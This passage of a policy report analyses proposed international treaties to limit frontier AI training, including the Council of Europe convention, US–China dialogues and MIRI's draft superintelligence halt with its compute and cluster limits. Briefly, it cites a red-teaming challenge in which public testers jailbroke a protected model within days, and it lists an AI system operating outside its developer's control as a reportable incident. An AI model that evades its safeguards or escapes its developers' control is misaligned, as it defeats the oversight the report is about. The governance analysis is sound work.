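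Any party, the conference or the Committee of Ministers can propose an amendment. The committee, on which every Council of Europe member state sits, decides whether to approve it. Canada, Japan and the United States would have no vote there because they are not members, while member states could vote even if they had never joined the convention. An approved amendment enters into force 30 days after every party has accepted it.

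This would count as a hard veto in the survey of environmental treaties. If all 21 current signatories became parties and 20 of them accepted an amendment, the amendment would still bind nobody. The clause also sets no deadline, so a government could block a change by never replying. This may be tolerable for a convention of broad principles, but would be unworkable for a compute limit.

### One ratification in two years

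By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The states include Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United States, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, which it did on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the next four must come from the 15 signatories that are member states. Even if four more governments ratified in December 2026, the convention would not enter into force until 1 April 2027, nearly 31 months after it opened for signature. The time since it opened already exceeds the median of 1.86 years for the treaties in Knowledge Ecology International's sample.

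The delay is striking because the convention requires so little of governments. They may not see it as urgent, or may be waiting to see what others do. American ratification looks unlikely while President Trump opposes global AI regulation. He rejected it at a summit in Shenzhen in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### Whether it could host a protocol on frontier AI

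The preamble allows for "further instruments to address specific issues", and the conference may consider them. A protocol on frontier AI is therefore legally possible, and its drafters could give it a technical annex and a faster amendment procedure.

The Council of Europe has added a ban to a framework convention before. Its convention on human rights and biomedicine opened for signature in April 1997, two months after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep. A protocol banning the cloning of human beings followed only nine months later, in January 1998, but ratification took another three years, and it entered into force in March 2001. Britain and Germany stayed out of both agreements. Cloning human beings was also easier to ban than large training runs would be, because no major industry depended on it.

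A frontier AI protocol would also be hard to extend to China. Only Council of Europe member states, the EU and states that helped to draft the AI convention may sign it. Other states, including China, can join only after it enters into force, and only if the Committee of Ministers invites them and every party consents. Drafters could open the protocol to states outside the convention and extend it to unreleased models and national security, but they would then be writing a new treaty that gained little from its link to the old one. The convention would better suit a protocol on common testing among the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan, who could begin without China's agreement.

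### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, with modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

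A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Trump and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI when Trump visited China in May 2026 (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side in talks planned for mid-September, which were to be the first official US-China talks devoted to AI in Trump's second term.

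Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Each government afterwards published its own list of results, the United States in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both lists announce a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due by the end of November. Neither tasks the dialogue with drafting rules or running technical trials.

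The American list refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)" and the Chinese list to AI. According to the White House, the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The difference probably does no harm in a discussion, but it could cause a dispute in a treaty. Most proposals to ban superintelligence use the word for AI that far exceeds human abilities. A duty to report "SI incidents" would cover nothing that has happened so far under that meaning, but it would cover any serious failure of an AI system under Trump's.

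Berkowitz also points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to report. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, whose history suggests which details are missing. The 1963 memorandum that created the hotline had an annex specifying the cable route, the backup radio link and the equipment at each end. In 1971 the two governments agreed on a list of events to report, including any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk starting a war. They also promised advance notice of missile launches toward each other's territory.

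An AI version could list events such as the theft of a leading model or an AI system operating outside its developer's control. The two governments could also notify each other of training runs above a certain size. They would have to agree on how to measure a run, but this would not limit anyone's training.

### What the leaders discussed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump did not say how they would define superintelligence (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

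On the same day, Trump told other Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump's two statements are compatible if the guardrails apply only to those two countries. They suggest that his administration would rather make a deal with China than join a treaty open to all countries.

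The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons, by contrast, appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting.

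Without a text, even the scope of the military agreement is uncertain. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (The News International, 2026) quotes Bessent as referring to "any" military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) instead describes an agreement about major strikes, and notes that neither side has explained how it will work. Human involvement could mean approving each strike or only switching the system on.

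The incident channel and the guardrails are political commitments, so either government could abandon them without breaching a treaty. Xinhua's September list does mention a more formal document, a memorandum on crisis communication that the two countries' armed forces agreed to conclude "as soon as possible". If they include AI incidents in it, they will have to define at least some of the terms that the leaders have left undefined.

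### The United Nations and the G20

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. Their annual report must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", and their mandate does not cover military AI. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

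The panel could still help treaty negotiators by giving them a shared account of the facts, such as how fast training efficiency is improving. The UN's climate panel did something similar when it published its first assessment in 1990, two years before governments adopted the climate convention. But an annual report would be too slow for adjusting a compute limit, and the panel cannot require companies to provide data.

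Governments, companies and campaigners discuss the panel's work at the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027. Its chairs summarise the discussion, but the Dialogue does not negotiate treaties. If governments wanted a treaty on AI, the General Assembly could open negotiations or adopt a finished text, as it did with the nuclear test ban.

The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, along with the EU, Britain, Japan and India. But it works by consensus, has no permanent staff and cannot bind its members. Its AI principles of September 2026 reportedly advise governments against creating new regulators specifically for AI. A government could follow that advice and still carry out an AI treaty, because its legislature could give an existing agency the power to license training runs and inspect data centres. The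 agency would also need staff who understand how developers train models.

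## A draft US–China agreement to halt superintelligence

The most detailed text for an agreement to limit AI training comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has warned for more than two decades that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. It appeared in the proceedings of an AI safety conference in July 2026. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and other states would join on terms those two had set.

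The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Prosecutors would not have to prove what a developer intended, whereas they might have to under a ban modelled on the chemical weapons treaty.

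### The four limits

| Limit | What it triggers |
|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Developers must report a training run in advance and get approval |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of a finished model, including any model older than the agreement |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on any training run |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Larger clusters may operate only in declared, monitored facilities |

Leading developers already train models with more computation than the draft would allow. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 times the permitted maximum of 10²⁴. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that maximum. People could keep using these models, because developers have published many of them and no government could recall every copy. The limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant to stop anyone from greatly improving them.

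Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing. Either could refuse, and the draft does not restrict their reasons. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. Officials could examine copies of the model during training and order a pause. They could also exempt work they considered safe, such as medical AI or self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

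Under the draft, officials would measure compute as either the raw number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever was higher, so a developer could not get under a limit by switching to lower precision. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, both count as training. It remains unclear whether to count the compute one model uses to write training data for another.

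Governments would have 120 days from entry into force to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. According to an appendix, however, governments would probably need until the second year to find all the clusters of between 16 and 100 chips.

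### What the draft leaves to annexes

The drafters put their best guesses for the limits in the main text to make it concrete, but suggest that a real agreement might keep such numbers elsewhere. They leave these matters to annexes they have not written:

- the exact definition of an AI chip, and a full list of the equipment for making one
- how officials would monitor an approved training run
- which factories and stages of production inspectors would watch, and by what methods
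- how owners would destroy old chips under supervision
- how governments would support research on better verification.

The first item could cause the most trouble. A cluster limit would have little effect until both governments agreed which chips to count, and each would have a reason to leave out chips that its own companies or armed forces rely on. The draft doesn't specify how the parties would adopt the annexes. It also has no rule on ratification or entry into force, so under the Vienna Convention's default it would take effect only when every negotiating state had consented.

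### Who can change a limit

Two bodies would share the power to change limits. The Coalition Technical Body would employ the experts, under a Director-General serving a four-year term. The Executive Council, which at first would have only the United States and China as members, would appoint the Director-General and act by consensus. Each Council member could also veto the Technical Body's decisions.

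Ordinarily, the Technical Body proposes a new limit through the Director-General, and the limit stands unless a Council member vetoes it. In an emergency, where inaction "poses a security risk", the Director-General can immediately change a compute limit, the cluster limit or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lasts thirty days unless both Council members approve an extension.

No treaty covered so far can change a rule that quickly. The fastest, the Montreal Protocol, took about eight months from the vote. But the old limit would return on day 31 if either Washington or Beijing vetoed the emergency change or, apparently, failed to reply. An ordinary change, by contrast, seems to stand if a government doesn't reply. The draft does not settle whether the Director-General could issue the same emergency order again the next day.

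The effect of a veto would depend on which limit had changed. If the ban on training went back up from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would still have to approve each run in between, so a government that had lost the argument in the Council could refuse its rival's runs one by one, although the rival would probably do the same. The lower limits have no such protection. Suppose a new method cut the compute needed for training to a quarter, and the Director-General lowered the cluster limit from 16 chips to 4. After a veto, clusters of 5 to 16 chips would again be unmonitored, and nobody would have to approve their smaller training runs.

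The commentary defends consensus as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, and consensus does prevent one government from raising a limit alone. But as training methods improve, a fixed limit permits more capable models without any vote, so a rule that makes tightening as hard as loosening favours the government that wants to keep training. The drafters could reverse the default and keep an emergency limit in force until both powers agreed to lift it. Perhaps neither would accept a Director-General with that much power, but they might accept reverting to a schedule of declining limits that they had already approved, as in the first Montreal timetable.

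National law would be another obstacle. Each party promises to stop companies from exceeding the limits and to create or empower an agency that can punish forbidden research. An emergency order would bind the American government immediately, but it could lapse before any company had to obey it, because an American agency would need longer than thirty days to write most rules. Congress could make such orders automatically binding on companies, but this would risk the constitutional challenge that the D.C. Circuit foresaw in the methyl bromide case.

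### The September 2025 version

MIRI's first version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. That draft has the same compute limits but would give much more power to a new International Superintelligence Agency.

| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, which may admit others |
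| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Majority of members voting | Both members |
| Annexes | A conference of all parties adopts them on the Council's recommendation | No procedure |
| Changing the main articles | No party objects | The Council agrees |
| Approving a run above 10²² FLOP | The agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors, in writing |
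| Ordering a surprise inspection | Majority of the Council | Both members |

In the September version, ten Council members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to keep a lower limit that both the United States and China opposed. The November version makes that impossible. This is more realistic, because neither country is likely to let others outvote it on its most valuable technology.

The change would give other states less say over the treaty. Under the November text, the Council can amend even the main articles without their agreement, though they can send in suggestions and attend a review conference every three years. MIRI's draft would therefore let amendments bind any party except the United States and China without its agreement, which very few environmental treaties allow.

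### How quickly chips reach the limits

The cluster limit and the compute limits depend on each other. An H100 performs about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so n chips at that speed reach a limit L after

t = L ÷ (n × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) seconds.

For 16 chips and a limit of 10²² FLOP, this comes to about 7.3 days. The same chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Real training runs do not reach full 16-bit speed, but the chips are twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so a run at half the 8-bit speed would take the same time. The drafters call this assumption "realistic but optimistic". At 40 per cent of the 16-bit speed, the times would be 18 days and five years.

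| H100s | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²³ | Time to 10²⁴ | When the draft expects governments to have found such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | Day 1 |

The draft's commentary calculates how long small, unmonitored clusters would take to perform 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and concludes that they are too slow to be useful for a banned training run. But someone with 16 chips, which nobody would have to declare, could train a published model past the legal limit of 10²³ operations in about ten weeks without being inspected. Lowering the cluster limit to 8 chips, which the commentary considers possible, would only double the time.

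### How long a fixed limit would last

The draft assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a rate taken from a 2024 study. At that rate, a fixed limit of 10²⁴ would, after two years, allow models with abilities that had needed 9 × 10²⁴ at the start. The same MIRI team also has a higher estimate, with a median of sixteenfold a year. At that rate, the limit would allow abilities that had needed 2.56 × 10²⁶.

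A model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP when the agreement began could be trained below the ban's compute threshold after 25 months at the threefold rate, or after ten months at the sixteenfold rate. The higher estimate describes how fast later developers catch up with an existing model, which is close to what a limit has to prevent. But those developers can learn from stronger contemporary models, so the rate might fall if nobody were training them.

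The cluster limit would become outdated just as fast. To give the same protection after two years of threefold annual gains, it would have to fall from 16 H100s to fewer than two. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, so inspectors would be looking for groups of perhaps 5 to 18 home machines. At the sixteenfold rate, the limit would have to fall to a single H100 after one year.

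This is why the draft also restricts research. If the restrictions cut efficiency gains to 20 per cent a year, it would take more than twelve years before a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP could be trained with little enough compute to escape the ban. Nobody knows whether the restrictions could slow progress that much. According to the draft, progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. After a similar discovery, even an annual review would come too late.

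### Whether training compute still measures capability

More training compute still tends to produce a more capable model when the methods are similar, but compute is a poor guide to capability when they differ. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to MIRI. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released in August 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half as much, but is much better at mathematics and programming. A rule requiring licences only for models above 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered GPT-4 but not the more capable gpt-oss-120B.

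The drafters use compute as a proxy for the capabilities they would prefer to limit. They accept that their plan relies on AI continuing to need large training runs, and that models which improve by reasoning for longer are an early sign that this is changing. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* goes further and assumes that better data and methods would keep improving AI under a compute limit.

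A limit on training would not control models that were already dangerous. Barnett, one of the drafters, argues that if such models existed, governments would have to monitor how people use chips to run them. They could look for forbidden work such as weapons design or AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. The November draft assumes this is not yet necessary, because models in August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption is harder to defend now that models do more of the work in AI research. A treaty negotiated today would need rules and an annex procedure that cover both training and running models.

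### Limits in other proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft that Finke credits to Miotti and Wasil, also bans AI above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires regulation above 10²¹. Unlike MIRI's draft, it bans possessing and using models above the limit, so companies would have to withdraw GPT-4 and its successors. Even at the threefold annual rate, two years of efficiency gains between the drafts mean that MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP allows about what 9 × 10²⁴ would have allowed in 2023.

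Miotti expects the limits to fall, and his draft would have the parties review them at least once a year. An agency would adjust the limits, but the parties would first have to negotiate its creation, and the draft contains no voting rule for the period until the agency exists. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratified it, even if neither state had an AI industry.

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight later proposals. Four set compute limits: MIRI's draft; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*; *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre. The other four focus on verification and don't specify limits. The last two plans in the table below limit a cluster's speed in operations per second, which the table converts into H100s.

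| Proposal | Training ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Cluster rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | States report large concentrations of chips |
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | 10²² | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| *Toward a Global Regime* | 10²⁵ | Not given | Not given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence above about 100 H100s, ban above about 10,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence above about 1,000 H100s, ban above about 100,000 |

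The limits in the strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of a thousand. If nobody lowered MIRI's limit, the strictest, efficiency gains would eventually allow models under it to be as capable as those the loosest proposals would permit today. This would take a little over six years at the threefold rate and two and a half at the sixteenfold rate. Negotiators could therefore gain more from agreeing on a good rule for changing the limit than from spending a long time on its initial value.

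The speed limits also offer protection by slowing developers down. At the maximum speed *A Narrow Path* allows, a developer would need at least three years to reach 10²⁷ operations, which would give other governments time to notice. At the maximum speed *Keep the Future Human* allows, it would need about four months.

### Who decides when to relax the limits

MIRI's agreement would have no end date. MIRI suggests that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving AI safety problems and experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence. It also mentions strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored development project. The articles contain no such test, so the two Council members would decide whether to lift the restrictions.

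Finke examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. The paper rates seven ways of deciding when to raise an AI limit. It gives most weight to whether the condition accurately shows that the danger has fallen, followed by a state's freedom to change course, how easily others can verify the condition, and whether earlier treaties used it.

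| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition set | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
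| A later body specifies the conditions | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Only progress in safety and preparedness rates high for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. In an experiment Finke describes, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had used the first result as its condition, governments would have raised the limit too early. Under a rule based on incidents, someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an incident.

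Finke therefore recommends setting the conditions later. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to raise them. The organisation would propose the conditions, but the parties would have to agree to them. If they could not agree, they might extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

Here the halt ends after five years unless it is extended, so a government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. Under MIRI's draft, the halt continues by default, and a government could refuse to relax it for as long as it liked. A compromise might let the limits continue after five years unless a large majority, including both leading powers, voted to raise them.

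The two proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke suggests four months' notice, which is shorter than in most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke's notice period is meant to let members respond if a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the leading members and begins to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members would have time to leave and stay ahead. If no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause.

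MIRI proposes twelve months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to do that. But Finke's proposed four months would give the remaining parties little protection if the departing state already had the chips. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a training run at a hundred times MIRI's limit within twelve days of leaving.

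### Hidden data centres

Critics can reasonably doubt that inspectors would find every cluster. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably identify sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Inspectors could not rule out a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips if a government actively hid it.

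MIRI proposes combining satellites with sales records, electricity data, interviews and reports from whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad. Sales records would help a great deal, since about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips have a known owner. Investigators might still be unable to trace on the order of a million chips.

The agreement could survive a small hidden site. A thousand H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days, but the drafters chose that limit because they thought models below it were safe. Those chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶. Ten thousand could reach it in about four months, so the agreement would depend on finding sites of that size, which are near the edge of what satellites can detect.

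*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the United States and China and finds that if both keep adding chips while they comply, either could secretly reach the frozen frontier faster by cheating later in the pause. MIRI's draft would address this by letting the Council cap annual chip production, but again both members would have to agree.

A surprise inspection needs consensus in the Council, so China and the United States could each block one on its own territory. Each would instead have to rely on its own intelligence services, as the draft encourages, and on the Technical Body's records, which both would receive in full.

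### The power of two governments

Every large training run in the world would need approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. A French company would need both approvals, but the French government would have no say over runs in the US or China. The drafters argue that a small Council can act faster and that these two countries matter most. They allow for new members, but each one would also have a veto.

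The draft also allows countries to attack data centres. If there is credible evidence that a state is building superintelligence, any party may take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and air strikes, after trying other means if time allows. These actions may also target states that never joined. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to when "an armed attack occurs", and a training run would be hard to classify as one. The Council would review each strike afterwards, although the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

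Governments could also abuse the agreement at home, because it would give them registers of chips and researchers. MIRI replies that the present course is more dangerous, because the first people to control a superintelligence, possibly fewer than ten, might hold unmatched power. If superintelligence is close, this is a good reason to prefer the agreement to an uncontrolled race, but it doesn't show that governments need all the powers in the draft. The drafters suggest narrow legal authority, openness and international oversight as safeguards, but leave most of the details to each country.

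### Limits on research

The research ban would affect many people who never train a large model. It would cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, ways of training AI across scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips. Parties could not fund, publish or teach prohibited work. The drafters estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. The main hardware companies employ about a million people.

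The November draft restricts less research than the first version, which restricted all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. It covers only work that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine inspections, and protects research on particular uses such as medicine. The boundary would still be difficult to draw. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which examines how governments could enforce such a ban, leaves open which research to forbid.

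In the United States, a ban on publishing would face a First Amendment challenge. The drafters cite the law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it. Whether that law is constitutional remains unsettled, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine before the Supreme Court could rule.

Their main reply is that a compute limit cannot last without the ban, and the calculations above support this. But governments that cannot accept strict research controls could instead lower the compute limits more often, which would make a fast amendment procedure more important. This would work only for a while, because inspectors could not enforce limits low enough to cover home computers.

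### Political will

MIRI accepts that governments are not ready to sign, but argues that many policies lack support until a crisis or a change in public opinion makes them possible. It proposes starting with smaller steps. First, the United States and China would promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as cyberattacks on power grids. Second, they would set up secure channels and notify each other of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits while testing inspection methods together. The incident channel the two countries announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second step.

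There are other signs of movement. MIRI points to calls from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. It has also collected Chinese government statements since 2017 that show willingness to engage on AI governance, though this falls far short of a willingness to stop training. President Trump prefers a deal with China to global rules, which fits the November draft better than the September one.

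The drafters expect more chips to spread and governments to build secret facilities during any wait for political support, and each year of efficiency gains makes smaller clusters dangerous. They also estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Each government therefore has reason to wait for the other. *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that even after signing, each would be tempted to continue in secret.

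## Treaties that work through national regulators

MIRI's draft would give American and Chinese inspectors a say over every large training run in the world. Two earlier proposals would leave inspection to each country's regulators and rely on international standards to keep their work comparable. Companies would reveal fewer secrets to foreigners under these proposals, but each government would have to trust a rival's regulators to restrain the rival's companies.

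### The conditional treaty

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose letting developers train models above a compute threshold only while regulators are satisfied that the risks are acceptable. Governments' AI safety institutes would set the threshold, decide how to count compute and revise both when necessary.

The institutes would test each model above the threshold at intervals during training, with access to its internal workings. They could also ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below agreed levels. Accredited private auditors would check how well the developer protected the model from theft and managed risk. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities and report how much compute each customer used.

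No conference or parliament would vote on a new threshold, so the institutes could in principle act quickly. The proposal sets no timetable but cites a suggestion by the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler that regulators revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. With revisions every two months, a threshold would be about 20 per cent too high by the next revision if efficiency tripled each year, and about 60 per cent too high if it rose sixteenfold. But the proposal also lacks a voting rule, and institutes from rival countries could easily take longer than two months to agree.

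The paper is also unclear about who could order a pause. Its summary gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development". Under the detailed provisions, however, the institutes only judge whether a risk is unacceptable, and member states must then make sure the developer stops. An institute could therefore halt a training run itself only if its national law allowed it to. The American institute has no such power today, so Congress would have to grant it.

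Suppose China's institute judged an American model too dangerous and the American institute disagreed. If every institute had to agree to a pause, the developer's government could always block it. If one institute's judgment were enough, the United States and China could each stop the other's companies. The Chinese institute would also have to rely on American test results, because governments would probably let only their own officials examine a model's internal workings. The parties could reduce this problem by letting any institute demand a repeat test by an agreed method, with training paused until the results were in. China would first have to decide who represents it, because five Chinese institutions share the functions of a safety institute, according to researchers.

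### What earlier proposals agree on

Scholefield and colleagues based their treaty on a review of proposals published since 2023. Most of these use a training compute threshold, generally lower than those in national laws, and expect to revise it as training becomes more efficient. Many also require tests of the models and protection against theft. They disagree on several basic questions:

| Question | Positions in the proposals and related research |
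|---|---|
| What should the threshold measure? | Training compute alone, or also the model's size, data or expected abilities |
| Who may train the most powerful models? | Any developer that passes the tests, only a joint international laboratory, or nobody |
| Who must prove the case? | Regulators must show danger, or developers must show safety |
| What legal form should the rules take? | A treaty, a framework convention with later protocols, or voluntary standards from existing bodies |

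The dispute over proof matters most for a pause. Luca Righetti, who researches AI testing, points out that a model that can answer hard biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti wants tests convincing enough to justify stopping a developer, such as a controlled trial of what novices can do with a model's help. Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers prove that their models are safe, as companies in other dangerous industries must, though they accept that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions.

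The conditional treaty requires developers to convince the institutes that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. But Britain's institute has warned that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. If the institutes applied the treaty strictly, they might never approve a model above the threshold, while a looser reading would let them approve one on weak evidence.

### Certifying countries

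Under the second proposal, an international body would check governments and leave them to regulate the companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) calls this body the International AI Organization.

The organisation would begin by writing minimum standards with national regulators and industry. These might require each country to license large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed customers. The organisation would adjust the compute threshold over time, but the proposal doesn't specify what vote this would require. The proposal suggests reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology.

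Auditors would then check whether a country had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them. The country's own officials would inspect its companies, so the auditors would not need to see a model's code. A small country without enough experts could ask the organisation to inspect companies on its behalf, but would still have to punish violations itself.

A country that passed would receive a certificate. Certified countries would refuse to import products if any AI in the supply chain came from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries. Imposing these bans could be a condition of certification, so a government that kept trading with uncertified countries would risk losing its certificate.

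This last rule addresses a common weakness of treaties, that every state would rather let another bear the burden of punishing a violator. Under certification, the penalty applies by default unless governments change the rules. Trager and colleagues admit that the same rule could make the system fragile. If one major market left, its trading partners might prefer weaker rules to losing that market.

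If national regulators kept companies' secrets within their own countries, it would also be harder to set the threshold, because the American government might not share an American company's more efficient training method. The organisation could lower the threshold at the American government's unexplained request, but other governments might suspect that the request was meant to hold back their companies. The organisation could instead estimate efficiency, without learning the method, from the compute developers reported and their models' test scores, but only after someone had trained and reported a model.

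### How aviation standards change

Aviation is one of the proposal's main models. The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which now has 193 member states. ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, most of them in the convention's 19 annexes.

The 36 governments on ICAO's Council can adopt a change to an annex by a two-thirds vote, so 24 governments can set a standard for all 193 members. The change takes effect unless a majority of all members disapprove. According to *ICAO Amendment Process*, an unofficial guide, a majority has never disapproved a change, and states normally have to apply a change about eight months after the vote.

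This is about as fast as a Montreal adjustment, but ICAO typically takes two years to get from a first proposal to the vote. Over the full 32 months, a compute limit would become about 19 times too high if efficiency tripled each year, and about 1,600 times too high if it rose sixteenfold each year.

States can depart from a standard without anyone's permission. Under Article 38, a government that finds a standard impracticable, or considers a different rule necessary, must notify ICAO immediately, or within 60 days if the standard has just changed. ICAO then informs the other members, which have to recognise the country's aircraft certificates and pilots' licences only if its rules are at least as strict as the international minimum.

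An AI treaty could copy this duty, so that a country that allowed larger training runs than the annex did would at least have to admit it. But other countries can keep out an unsafe aircraft much more easily than they can protect themselves from a dangerous model, which could spread over the internet or help someone make a weapon.

### Audits and downgrades

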